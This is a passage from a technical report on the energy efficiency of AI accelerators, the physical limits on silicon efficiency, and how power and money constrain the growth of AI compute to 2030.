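| Tegra X1 to Titan X, single images, both 32-bit | × 8.6 | × 3.5 | 0.58 |
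| Tegra X1 to Titan X, batches of 128, both 32-bit | × 21 | × 1.8 | 0.20 |

(The 5 nm figure for energy covers switching only.)

The two GPUs, as they appear in the survey, have the slope closest to 1. That slope falls to 0.58 when both chips use the same precision and to 0.20 when both also have enough work. The survey's one-for-one trade-off between the two GPUs therefore came largely from the test conditions.

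No single line describes the effect of changing one chip's speed, because the slope can be well above 1, near 1 or below 0, depending on the chip's voltage and fixed power.

### Are faster accelerators less efficient?

Eleven points are too few to show whether fast chips are generally less efficient, but much larger surveys exist. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has tracked AI accelerators since 2018, starting with 57 and reaching more than 120 in 2025. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) plots each accelerator's peak operations per second against its peak power, using publicly available figures. The accelerators range from speech detectors that use less than a watt to data-centre systems that use many kilowatts.

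Along the 2018 boundary, power rises with the square of speed, so a chip with 100 times the power would be only 10 times as fast. Two entries in the laboratory's data table, *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* (Reuther, 2025), show a very different pattern. Maxim's MAX78000, a microcontroller, performs up to 56 billion operations per second at 28 milliwatts. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs up to 2,310 trillion at 959 watts. The TPU uses 34,000 times as much power and is 41,000 times as fast. Along the boundary, that increase in power would make it only 185 times as fast.

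The rest of the table supports this comparison. The medians below cover the table's chips and cards but not complete systems. A few chips count twice because the table lists them at two precisions.

| Peak power | Entries | Median TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 W | 21 | 1.3 |
| 1 to 10 W | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 to 100 W | 26 | 1.3 |
| 100 W and above | 81 | 0.9 |

If all these chips lay along a boundary like the one from 2018, efficiency would fall about threefold with each tenfold increase in power, or about 30-fold from the first row to the last. Median efficiency falls by less than a third, and even that may overstate the effect of size, since the entries for large chips more often use 16-bit arithmetic. Efficiency varies far more within each row. Among the chips under 1 watt, it ranges from 0.2 TOPS/W to more than 50.

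Peak figures are a limited test because a chip reaches its peak only when every arithmetic unit is busy. They can't show how a large chip performs on one image at a time. *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2021) also compiles benchmark results for a subset of chips and compares them with the peaks.

The Lincoln surveys also suggest that any boundary drawn from existing chips soon goes out of date. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2020) noted that many recent chips had peak efficiencies above 1 TOPS/W, and the laboratory's 2022 paper attributed performance gains to denser transistors and lower precision. Design matters too, as Groq's 12 nm accelerator often outperforms chips with smaller transistors, according to Reuther and colleagues' 2025 survey.

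Two surveys that include research chips found that speed and efficiency can improve together. Bose and colleagues found a positive correlation between throughput and peak efficiency among chips from 2017 to 2019. They explain that a faster chip spreads its fixed power over more operations, and that lower precision saves energy and shortens circuit delays. Nikonov and Young estimated energy and delay for the small network LeNet on a range of fabricated chips. The spiking chips drew less power than ordinary accelerators but were so much slower that they used more energy per inference.

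Nikonov and Young's estimates deserve less weight than measurements. For a speech-recognition network on Loihi, their method gave 6 microjoules per inference, while the measured figure was 770. They also warn that the image and speech networks they chose may not suit spiking chips.

### The trade-offs that remain

Running a chip faster still makes it less efficient when its clock and voltage are already high, as on an uncapped H100. But a service that can divide its images among more GPUs can avoid this loss by buying more hardware, so the tradeoff isn't a physical limit on throughput.

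Latency limits are harder to work around. A robot that needs one answer quickly can't use a large batch, and a second chip helps only if the two can efficiently split the work of processing a single image. In that case, a small chip may be more efficient, as the Tegra X1 was in NVIDIA's single-image tests.

Chip size itself reduces efficiency, though by less than the boundary implies. Bose and colleagues found that chips with more on-chip memory tended to be less efficient, which they attribute to moving data over longer distances. In the formula for the energy-delay product, N is independent of M, but the extra wiring in a larger chip raises the energy per bit.

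Finally, a chip can gain both speed and efficiency by giving up flexibility. In their 2025 survey, Reuther and colleagues rank CPUs lowest on parallel performance and operations per watt, GPUs in the middle, and fully custom ASICs highest on both. A custom ASIC takes months to change, while code on a CPU can be changed in seconds.

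## How much more efficient can silicon become?

The most explicit estimate puts the practical limit for silicon at about 300 times the efficiency of a leading 2026 GPU, with both doing 4-bit arithmetic. That figure could easily be five times too high or too low. The chip industry's roadmap to 2037 projects only a small part of that gain. Thermodynamics would allow far higher efficiency, but only in machines that work very differently from today's chips.

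### Landauer's bound

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases information. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the number of possible states fall overall, so the cell's surroundings have to gain some, which means that they absorb heat:

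heat per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) points out that this number isn't directly comparable with a chip's operations per joule, because a single arithmetic operation changes many bits.

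A switch that used only kT ln 2, Landauer's bound, would be too unreliable to use. A chip holds each bit in place with an energy barrier, and random thermal motion crosses a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half at kT ln 2. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each cycle at 1.83 GHz, keeping the whole chip to one thermal error per year takes a barrier of about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is nearly 90 times Landauer's bound.

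An ordinary chip turns all of that energy into heat at every switch, and one multiplication takes many switches. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between its transistors and to fetch numbers from memory. Today's logic gates use at least 100 attojoules per switch, about 35,000 times the bound.

### An estimate for practical chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far chips of the present kind could improve. They split the energy of one 4-bit operation into two parts:

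switching energy = energy per switch × number of switches

wire energy = capacitance per unit length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

The analysis excludes three smaller sources of energy use. Storing bits takes little energy, and brief short circuits during switching increase energy use by at most a factor of 1.5. Leakage is also small in recent transistor designs, at about 0.01 watts for 80 billion transistors.

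The estimate of switches per operation starts from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. Its 16 AND gates and 12 adders need 368 transistors, rounded down to 300. If a tenth of these transistors switch during an operation, the minimum is 30 switches. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that supporting circuitry raises the transistor count tenfold and that every transistor switches.

A tenfold overhead seems realistic based on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 transistors a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

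The wire estimate assumes that each switch charges one wire, about five times as long as the spacing between transistors. Ho and colleagues based the longest wire on the 38-nanometre spacing that the industry's roadmap forecasts for 2037, and the shortest on a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, which comes from the smallest transistors that other researchers think possible. The midpoints below are geometric, so each is as many times above the minimum as it is below the maximum.

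| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (attojoules) | 100 or more | 0.03–1 | 0.17 |
| Switches, and wires, per operation | – | 30–3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (femtofarads per mm) | 200 | 20–200 | 63 |
| Wire length per switch (nm) | 240 | 12.5–190 | 49 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.7 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.24 |

At the midpoints, switching takes 52 attojoules per operation and the wires take 55. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or about 210 attojoules each. This is about twice the sum of the two midpoints, because a high draw for either part dominates the total.

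The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so roughly two-thirds of the draws should fall between 0.9 × 10¹⁵ and 24 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. This spread reflects only the researchers' uncertainty about the inputs, so a mistake in the model itself could put the true limit outside it.

Some of the model's choices make the limit look too high. The wire lengths represent the inside of an arithmetic unit, and they leave out the long wires to memory. Ho and colleagues also say that ignoring leakage is safe only while the supply voltage stays fairly high, yet their range goes down to 0.1 volts. (They list a maximum of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule for the wires alone, but their own ranges give 1.3 × 10¹⁹.)

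The estimate covers only digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn nearly all their switching energy into heat, so it doesn't apply to analogue, optical or reversible computers, or to chips that compute inside their memory.

### The gap for the chips of 2026

Ho and colleagues put the limit at 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so they converted the limit to 16 bits. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That lowers the limit to 290 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100.

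Repeating the calculation for newer chips requires care with the manufacturers' figures. NVIDIA advertises 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, the GPU in its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, but that figure includes multiplications the chip skips because a weight is zero. When it skips none, the chip performs 35 quadrillion per second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, the chip's power rating rose from 1,800 to 2,300 watts before its launch.

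Microsoft's *Maia 200* rates the company's own inference chip at 750 watts. The speeds of that chip and of Google's seventh-generation TPU come from a table in heise online's *Microsoft Azure*, which estimates the TPU's power at 1,000 watts. The H100's 8-bit speed in the table below is half the figure in Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, because that figure counts operations on zeros that the chip skips.

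| Chip | Precision | Trillion operations per joule | Estimated limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 | 290 | 210× |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2.8 | 1,200 | 420× |
| TPU, 7th generation | 16-bit | 2.3 | 290 | 130× |
| TPU, 7th generation | 8-bit | 4.6 | 1,200 | 250× |
| Maia 200 | 16-bit | 1.7 | 290 | 170× |
| Maia 200 | 8-bit | 6.8 | 1,200 | 170× |
| Maia 200 | 4-bit | 14 | 4,700 | 350× |
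| Rubin | 16-bit | 1.7 | 290 | 170× |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 7.6 | 1,200 | 150× |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 15 | 4,700 | 310× |

The gap between the best chip and the limit is about 130-fold at 16 bits, 150-fold at 8 bits and 310-fold at 4 bits. It is widest at 4 bits because the limit rises fourfold each time the precision halves, while Rubin's speed only doubles from 8 to 4 bits. The fourfold rise applies to multiplication but not to moving data, so the 4-bit gap may overstate what designers can gain.

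These are peak speeds at rated power. If Rubin drew only the original 1,800 watts at the same speed, its 4-bit gap would be 240-fold. The gap would be 420-fold if measured over a whole rack, which NVIDIA rates at 227 kilowatts for 72 GPUs.

Katti and colleagues put the floor for CMOS much higher, at around 100 femtojoules per operation, but Rubin already uses only 66. They cite Ho and colleagues as one of their sources, yet their figure is nearly 500 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate for 4-bit arithmetic.

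### How much came from lower precision

Rubin appears 11 times as efficient as the H100 when its 4-bit arithmetic is compared with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. At the same precision, it is 2.7 times as efficient for 8-bit operations and only 1.2 times as efficient for 16-bit ones. Switching from 8 to 4 bits on Rubin contributes another factor of two to the 11-fold gain.

Even the gains at equal precision don't isolate the effect of better manufacturing. Rubin performs 4.4 times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, which suggests that NVIDIA devoted much of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Its 16-bit efficiency may even have fallen since the previous generation. Sharma lists about 4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule for the B200, but that figure includes operations skipped because they involve zeros. Without those, the B200 performs about 2 trillion per joule, compared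 with Rubin's 1.7 trillion.

NVIDIA itself treats precision as central. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company's engineers described moving from 8-bit weights in 2023 to 4-bit weights, and then to skipping small values in 2026. Rubin can skip two of every four values, which could at best double its speed, but NVIDIA's ratings rise by only a factor of 1.4.

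Gains from lower precision are limited because a number needs at least one bit. Going from 4 bits to 1 would cut the energy of multiplication by at most a factor of 16 and that of moving data by at most a factor of four. Lost accuracy will probably end the reductions before they reach 1 bit, since accuracy already suffered in TrueNorth's 1-bit network and in some 4-bit ones. The estimated limit assumes 4-bit arithmetic, so better hardware would have to close nearly all of the 310-fold gap between Rubin and that limit.

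### What is slowing down

Computers' operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that, according to studies that Ho and colleagues cite. Their paper also quotes the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, which expects little help from the basic properties of transistors and wires:

- Supply voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts by 2037.
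- The spacing between transistors falls from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.
- Wire capacitance per millimetre stays the same, as it has since 2007.

Together, the first two changes would make charging a wire 1.7 times as efficient. The midpoints of Ho and colleagues' ranges imply an improvement of about 130-fold over today. Lower voltage contributes a factor of eight, shorter wires a factor of five, and lower capacitance a factor of three.

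If chips reach only the roadmap's values and designers cut each 4-bit operation to 300 wires, the wires alone would use 4.1 femtojoules per operation. That would cap efficiency at about 16 times Rubin's. Most of that gain would come from leaner design.

Voltage is hard to lower because transistors don't switch off completely. At room temperature, cutting a normal transistor's leakage current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts at its input. The theoretical minimum supply is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Simulated circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, because below that leakage outweighs the saving. Another analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts to control leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current for useful speed. Raising the voltage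 from the midpoint to 0.5 volts would increase total energy per operation 2.6-fold.

Wires are hard to improve for a different reason. Making a wire thinner reduces its capacitance somewhat but raises its resistance more, so signals take longer to arrive. Better insulation between wires could cut capacitance by a factor of about four at most, and the best insulators are often too brittle for chip manufacturing.

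Memory cells have also become harder to shrink. Katti and colleagues report that SRAM, DRAM and flash all face severe scaling limits below about 10 nanometres. Chipmakers have responded by increasing the memory per chip, from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on Rubin, and speeding up the connections to it, but each memory access still uses energy.

The energy needed to read weights from memory would matter more if arithmetic became more efficient. At about 5 picojoules per bit, reading a 4-bit weight from DRAM takes 20 picojoules, as much as about 300 operations on Rubin. ResNet-50 uses each weight for 306 operations per image, so reading the weights for a single image takes about as much energy as the arithmetic. At Ho and colleagues' limit, 20 picojoules would be enough for 94,000 operations, and the two would be equal only with a batch of about 300 images. Without better memory, a chip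 that processed one image at a time would get only a small part of the 310-fold gain.

### Is the brain already at the limit?

*Brain Efficiency* (Jacob Cannell, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic about chips. It argues that the human brain is within about a factor of 10 of the energy limit for a computer of its size, and that GPUs were within a factor of 10 to 100 of theirs. If so, hardware would have little room to improve after AI matched the brain.

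Cannell argues that a switch needs about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, to work reliably, which is close to the figure calculated above for the H100. The essay treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that passing a bit along uses this much energy at every tile. That gives roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 if the wire runs at a tenth of the voltage with error correction. Real chip wires use about 100 femtojoules, which Cannell takes as evidence for the model.

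The standard capacitor formula gives the same answer without using tiles. A millimetre of wire has a capacitance of about 200 femtofarads, so switching it between 0 and 1 volt takes 100 femtojoules per bit change. The two models disagree at lower voltages. At 0.1 volts, the formula gives 1 femtojoule, a tenth of Cannell's minimum.

The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above thermal noise, but a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both, and wire energy grows with the square of the voltage, so their wires use around half a million times more energy than noise alone requires. Byrnes also argued that the voltage rises almost simultaneously along a short wire, so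 the wire doesn't copy the bit from tile to tile and Landauer's bound on erasing bits doesn't apply at each nanometre.

A commercial coaxial cable is a counterexample to Cannell's minimum of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), which announced the winners of a small prize for checking Cannell's claims, quotes the calculation. A 1-watt signal at 5 GHz loses over 90% of its power as heat along 100 metres of this cable. The cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. No real receiver would reach that data rate, and the cable is much too thick for a chip, but a fundamental limit should hold for thick wires too.

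Cannell has since described the wire figure as a trade-off between energy, size and speed rather than a fundamental bound. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, argues that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, and that a machine can in principle recover the extra energy it spends on reliability. In a reply, Cannell said that the earlier essay's limits apply only to conventional, irreversible computers. Both of DaemonicSigil's points are correct, but neither shows that anyone can build such a machine.

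The critics also questioned the estimate for synapses, the connections between neurons. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how a brain could be near the limit when each spike moves thousands of molecules and ions irreversibly. Cannell answered that a synapse multiplies analogue values and needs many particles for precision. A count of N particles varies randomly by about √N, so telling 256 levels (8 bits) apart takes around 256², or 65,000, particles.

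This answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the assumed precision. *Brain Efficiency* itself cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in one part of the brain. Five bits would take only about 1,000 particles, which would lower the minimum energy by a factor of 64. The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020).

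The prize's organiser, who judged the entries as a layman, was initially sympathetic to Cannell but came to think that the tile model was probably invalid. Cannell's practical conclusion about chips is less doubtful. Ege Erdil, one of the winners, co-wrote the 2023 estimate. Its central figure allows more improvement than Cannell's 10 to 100, but its uncertainty range overlaps with his. Byrnes, too, doubts that wires running at a few millivolts will reach commercial chips soon.

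Even if the brain is efficient, that wouldn't prove that silicon has little room left to improve. Sharma estimates that the brain performs between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, depending on what counts as an operation. Rubin's peak of 1.5 × 10¹³ is below that range, while Ho and colleagues' limit for silicon is close to the top of it.

### Memristors and analogue memory

Katti and colleagues' 2026 comparison of processors doesn't include the all-memristor network that Yi and colleagues proposed in 2018. Yi and colleagues made the vanadium dioxide devices with a yield above 98%, and one device survived 26.6 million switching cycles without visible change. A neuron firing 1,000 times per second would complete that many cycles in about seven hours, so the test was too short to establish a useful lifetime.

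Passive memristors are more developed and serve as memory on otherwise ordinary silicon chips. TSMC, Intel and other manufacturers offer several kinds, although most commercial versions store only one bit per cell. Research chips store many levels per cell and use these cells for analogue computing.

An analogue array holds each weight as the conductance of a cell where a row wire crosses a column wire. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. The current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on each column, so the array performs every MAC at once without fetching a weight. Converters have to turn the digital inputs into voltages and the output currents back into digital values.

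Bowen and colleagues calculate the energy of these conversions for an array with N inputs and M outputs that processes L sets of inputs before its weights change:

energy per operation = (input conversion ÷ M) + (setting a weight ÷ L) + (output conversion ÷ N)

A layer of the CNN ResNet-152 typically has about 1,024 inputs and 256 outputs, and processes 3,969 sets of inputs for a one-megapixel image. If every conversion and every weight setting took 1 picojoule, an operation would use 5 femtojoules with the weights set once, but about 1,000 femtojoules if the array had to reload them for each set of inputs. To be efficient, an analogue chip therefore needs large layers, and either room for the whole network or enough sets of inputs between reloads to make up for the energy that reloading uses.

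Measured chips are much less efficient than this calculation suggests. IBM's HERMES has 64 analogue cores with phase-change memory, in which heat switches a material between high and low resistance. Katti and colleagues list it at 9.76 TOPS/W in its low-precision mode and 2.48 TOPS/W in its high-precision mode. The low-precision figure is slightly above Rubin's 8-bit peak and the high-precision figure is slightly below the H100's, although HERMES uses an older 14 nm process.

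NorthPole, an all-digital chip of similar age, achieved about 4.5 TOPS/W while running ResNet-50, so analogue memory has no clear efficiency lead in image classification yet. Katti and colleagues think variation between cells and the limited number of weights per chip are bigger obstacles for HERMES than the energy its converters use.

### Light, low-voltage switches and reversible logic

Photonic processors compute with light, for example by letting beams interfere in a grid of adjustable elements. Bowen and colleagues' formula applies to them too, because they still have to convert data from digital numbers to light and back. Using light also adds overhead. A detector measures only brightness, so recovering a negative number takes an extra interference step, and each element can need two control voltages. The analysis is theoretical, and its lead author works at Neurophos, a company that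 develops photonic chips, so the predicted savings still need testing on a working image classifier.

Light could also replace some of a chip's wires. It works well for long links, but Cannell notes that its wavelength is about 1,000 times the size of the smallest electronic parts, so optical components are too bulky for the short connections that fill a chip. Byrnes agrees, and knows of no plan for optical links efficient enough to replace 90% of the wiring.

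A switch that worked at a few millivolts would more directly reduce the energy used in the wires. Byrnes lists several candidates, including a tiny mechanical lever that closes a contact. The barrier against thermal errors equals charge times voltage, and a transistor moves single electrons, so it needs about half a volt. A lever carrying 1,000 electron charges would have the same barrier at half a millivolt. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these approaches, but making billions of such switches fast, reliable and compatible with chip factories is much harder.

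Reversible logic is the only one of these routes that avoids Landauer's bound itself. When an ordinary AND gate outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so information about the input is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it doesn't have to erase anything. If the circuit also raises and lowers its voltages gradually, it can return most of the stored energy to the supply, and slower changes lose less energy.

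Reversible computers are larger, slower and more sensitive to noise than ordinary ones. They have to store intermediate results until they can undo them, and they can't clean up small errors at every step as ordinary logic does. Correcting those errors means erasing bits, which uses up part of the energy that reversibility saves. Ho and colleagues add that signals would have to be synchronized across the chip, which would require a substantial redesign. In 2023, Cannell described the field as little more than one researcher and some graduate students.

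## What do hardware limits imply for the growth of AI compute?

Power, money and chip supply will probably slow the growth of AI compute long before silicon reaches its efficiency limit. At the recent pace, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would take about 18 years. Even with those gains, if compute kept growing fourfold a year, AI's power use would have to triple every year, and within five years AI would need more electricity than the world uses now.

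### Power times efficiency

A data centre's computing speed is its power multiplied by the number of operations it gets from each joule:

operations per second = power × operations per joule

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, needed 300 megawatts in March 2025. Its 200,000 NVIDIA GPUs could perform 2.0 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, or 0.66 trillion operations per joule. An H100 alone performs 1.4 trillion per joule. The whole site performs less than half as many because it also powers CPUs, network switches, power converters and cooling.

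A limit on each chip, like the 2018 boundary, affects cost, space and latency but doesn't cap total compute, because an operator can add chips (at Colossus, for about $35,000 of hardware each). But if the power supply is fixed, a limit on operations per joule caps total compute no matter how many chips share the power.

### Trends since 2019

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers. They estimated growth rates from 57 that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time.

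| Property | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Operations per joule | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |

Most of the growth in AI compute came from using more power. Chips became about 1.6 times as fast each year, of which a factor of 1.34 came from better efficiency and the remaining factor of 1.2 from higher power draw per chip. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year to efficiency.

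These rates are calculated from peak speed and peak power, and many of the power figures are estimates based on chip counts. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The rates are for 16-bit precision, so they exclude the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

More recent data show faster growth but a similar rate of efficiency improvement. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold per year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so efficiency must have risen about 1.4-fold per year.

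Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in each of those years, so its compute per watt grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year.

The largest sites are ahead of the earlier trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading system would need 600 megawatts in June 2026 and 1 gigawatt in June 2027, including cooling. By November 2026, an Amazon site in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site would have 2,263 megawatts in 2028, roughly in line with the extrapolated 2 gigawatts.

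AI computing power is growing more slowly worldwide than at the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI doesn't find the change statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for the next generation of chips.

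The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, partly because companies train for longer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training time has grown 1.4-fold per year. At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would last 16 months, so longer training can't add much more.

### What fourfold growth would need

If compute grows fourfold per year and efficiency 1.34-fold, power has to grow about threefold per year (4 ÷ 1.34). It starts from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI obtained this figure by multiplying the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling.

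| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Power growth per year | Compute after five years | AI power at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.34× | 3.0× | 1,000× | 7,100 GW |
| 2.5× | 1.4× | 1.8× | 98× | 545 GW |
| 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.25× | 16× | 90 GW |

The last row works backwards from an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that the electricity use of AI data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030.

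The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3,300 GW, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). If AI's power use tripled every year from 30 GW, it would pass that average in a little over four years. Chips don't always run at full power, but even if they averaged 60% of it, this would take only about six months longer.

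Efficiency could keep improving for much longer than that. The estimated limit for silicon is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. At 34% growth a year, going from the H100's level to that limit would take about 18 years. The estimate could be off by a factor of five either way, which gives a range of 13 to 24 years. Progress might stall earlier if transistors improve only as much as the industry's roadmap expects. Wires would then cap efficiency at about 16 times Rubin's, which the current trend would reach in less than ten years.

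With a fixed power supply, a sudden 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would cover only 3.8 years of compute growth at fourfold per year. If the efficiency limit were five times higher, reaching it would cover 5 years. Learning exactly where the limit lies would therefore change the long-run forecast much less than learning how fast the power supply can grow.

### Forecasts of demand and supply

The IEA, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, expects electricity use to triple in AI data centres and rise 40% in conventional ones over the same period. These figures imply that AI data centres used roughly 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 58 GW.

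Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives a much higher figure. AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The figures differ partly because power demand at full load exceeds average use. The IEA also expects equipment shortages to hold back construction, while Ostrovsky extends a trend and argues that supply will probably keep up.

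The best argument for Ostrovsky's view is that chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Colossus's hardware cost about $7 billion, while the 10.5 TWh needed to run the site at full power for four years would cost about $1.6 billion at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that can buy the chips can therefore afford to pay well above the usual price for power. xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. Ostrovsky also cites an estimate that the US grid could free up 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the reductions made at times of peak demand, though few can do so easily yet.

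Spending more doesn't remove delays, however. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a data centre with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of such projects in the United States. The agency expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Jon Peddie Research describes OpenAI as short of power rather than money or floor space, and quotes NVIDIA as saying that "the data center is power-limited today."

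The IEA's caution seems justified if worldwide growth is 2.5-fold per year. Reaching 545 GW by 2030 would mean adding about 100 GW annually. The IEA expects the world's average electricity use, for all purposes, to rise by about 120 GW per year through 2027, so AI would need most of that increase. The US total of 100 GW is more plausible but would allow only much slower growth in compute.

A single site reaches its power limit sooner. If the trend reported by Pilz and colleagues continues, a supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW. Companies can get around this limit by linking several sites, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen of them. As with chips, adding sites avoids the limit on each one but still draws on the same overall power supply.

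### Other bottlenecks

Memory may hold back growth before power does. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Kauf also lists several other bottlenecks, including advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor), electrical transformers, grid connections and transmission lines.

Money is another constraint, with its own identity:

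growth in compute sold = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold per year since 2023, so 2.5-fold annual growth in compute requires spending to rise about 1.7-fold per year. The largest technology companies' capital spending is growing at close to that rate. According to the IEA, it exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and should rise by another 75% in 2026. If it kept growing 1.7-fold per year, it would reach nearly $6 trillion in 2030. Companies can no longer pay for data centres entirely from their own funds, so growth also depends on whether investors expect a return.

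Memory, grid equipment and finance are therefore likely to limit the growth of AI compute until about 2030. The total power supply will matter more the longer rapid growth continues, and growth will reach the efficiency limit last. Efficiency still matters now, because an operator with a fixed grid connection can add compute only by getting more operations from each joule.

### From images to text

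Most of the evidence on image classifiers also applies to language models. In both, batching saves energy, moving data uses more energy than arithmetic, and a chip's rated power excludes much of the power the whole system uses. However, the balance between memory and arithmetic is different in language models.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so for each token the chip has to reread every weight the model uses. It then performs about two operations per weight for each token, compared with about 306 per weight for each image in ResNet-50.

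On Rubin, reading a 4-bit weight from memory takes as much energy as about 300 operations, so reading the weights for a single user takes about 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Serving about 150 users together would make the two equal. Processing a prompt is more like processing a batch of images, because all its tokens are available at once and can share each weight.

Users can share the weights but not the cache, in which the chip keeps intermediate results from each user's text. Suppose a 1-kilowatt chip runs a model with 20 billion 8-bit weights, and its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second. For each step, it reads 20 gigabytes of weights plus 0.2 gigabytes of cache per user:

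seconds per token = (20 + 0.2 × users) ÷ 4,000

| Users | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 182 | 1,818 | 0.55 |
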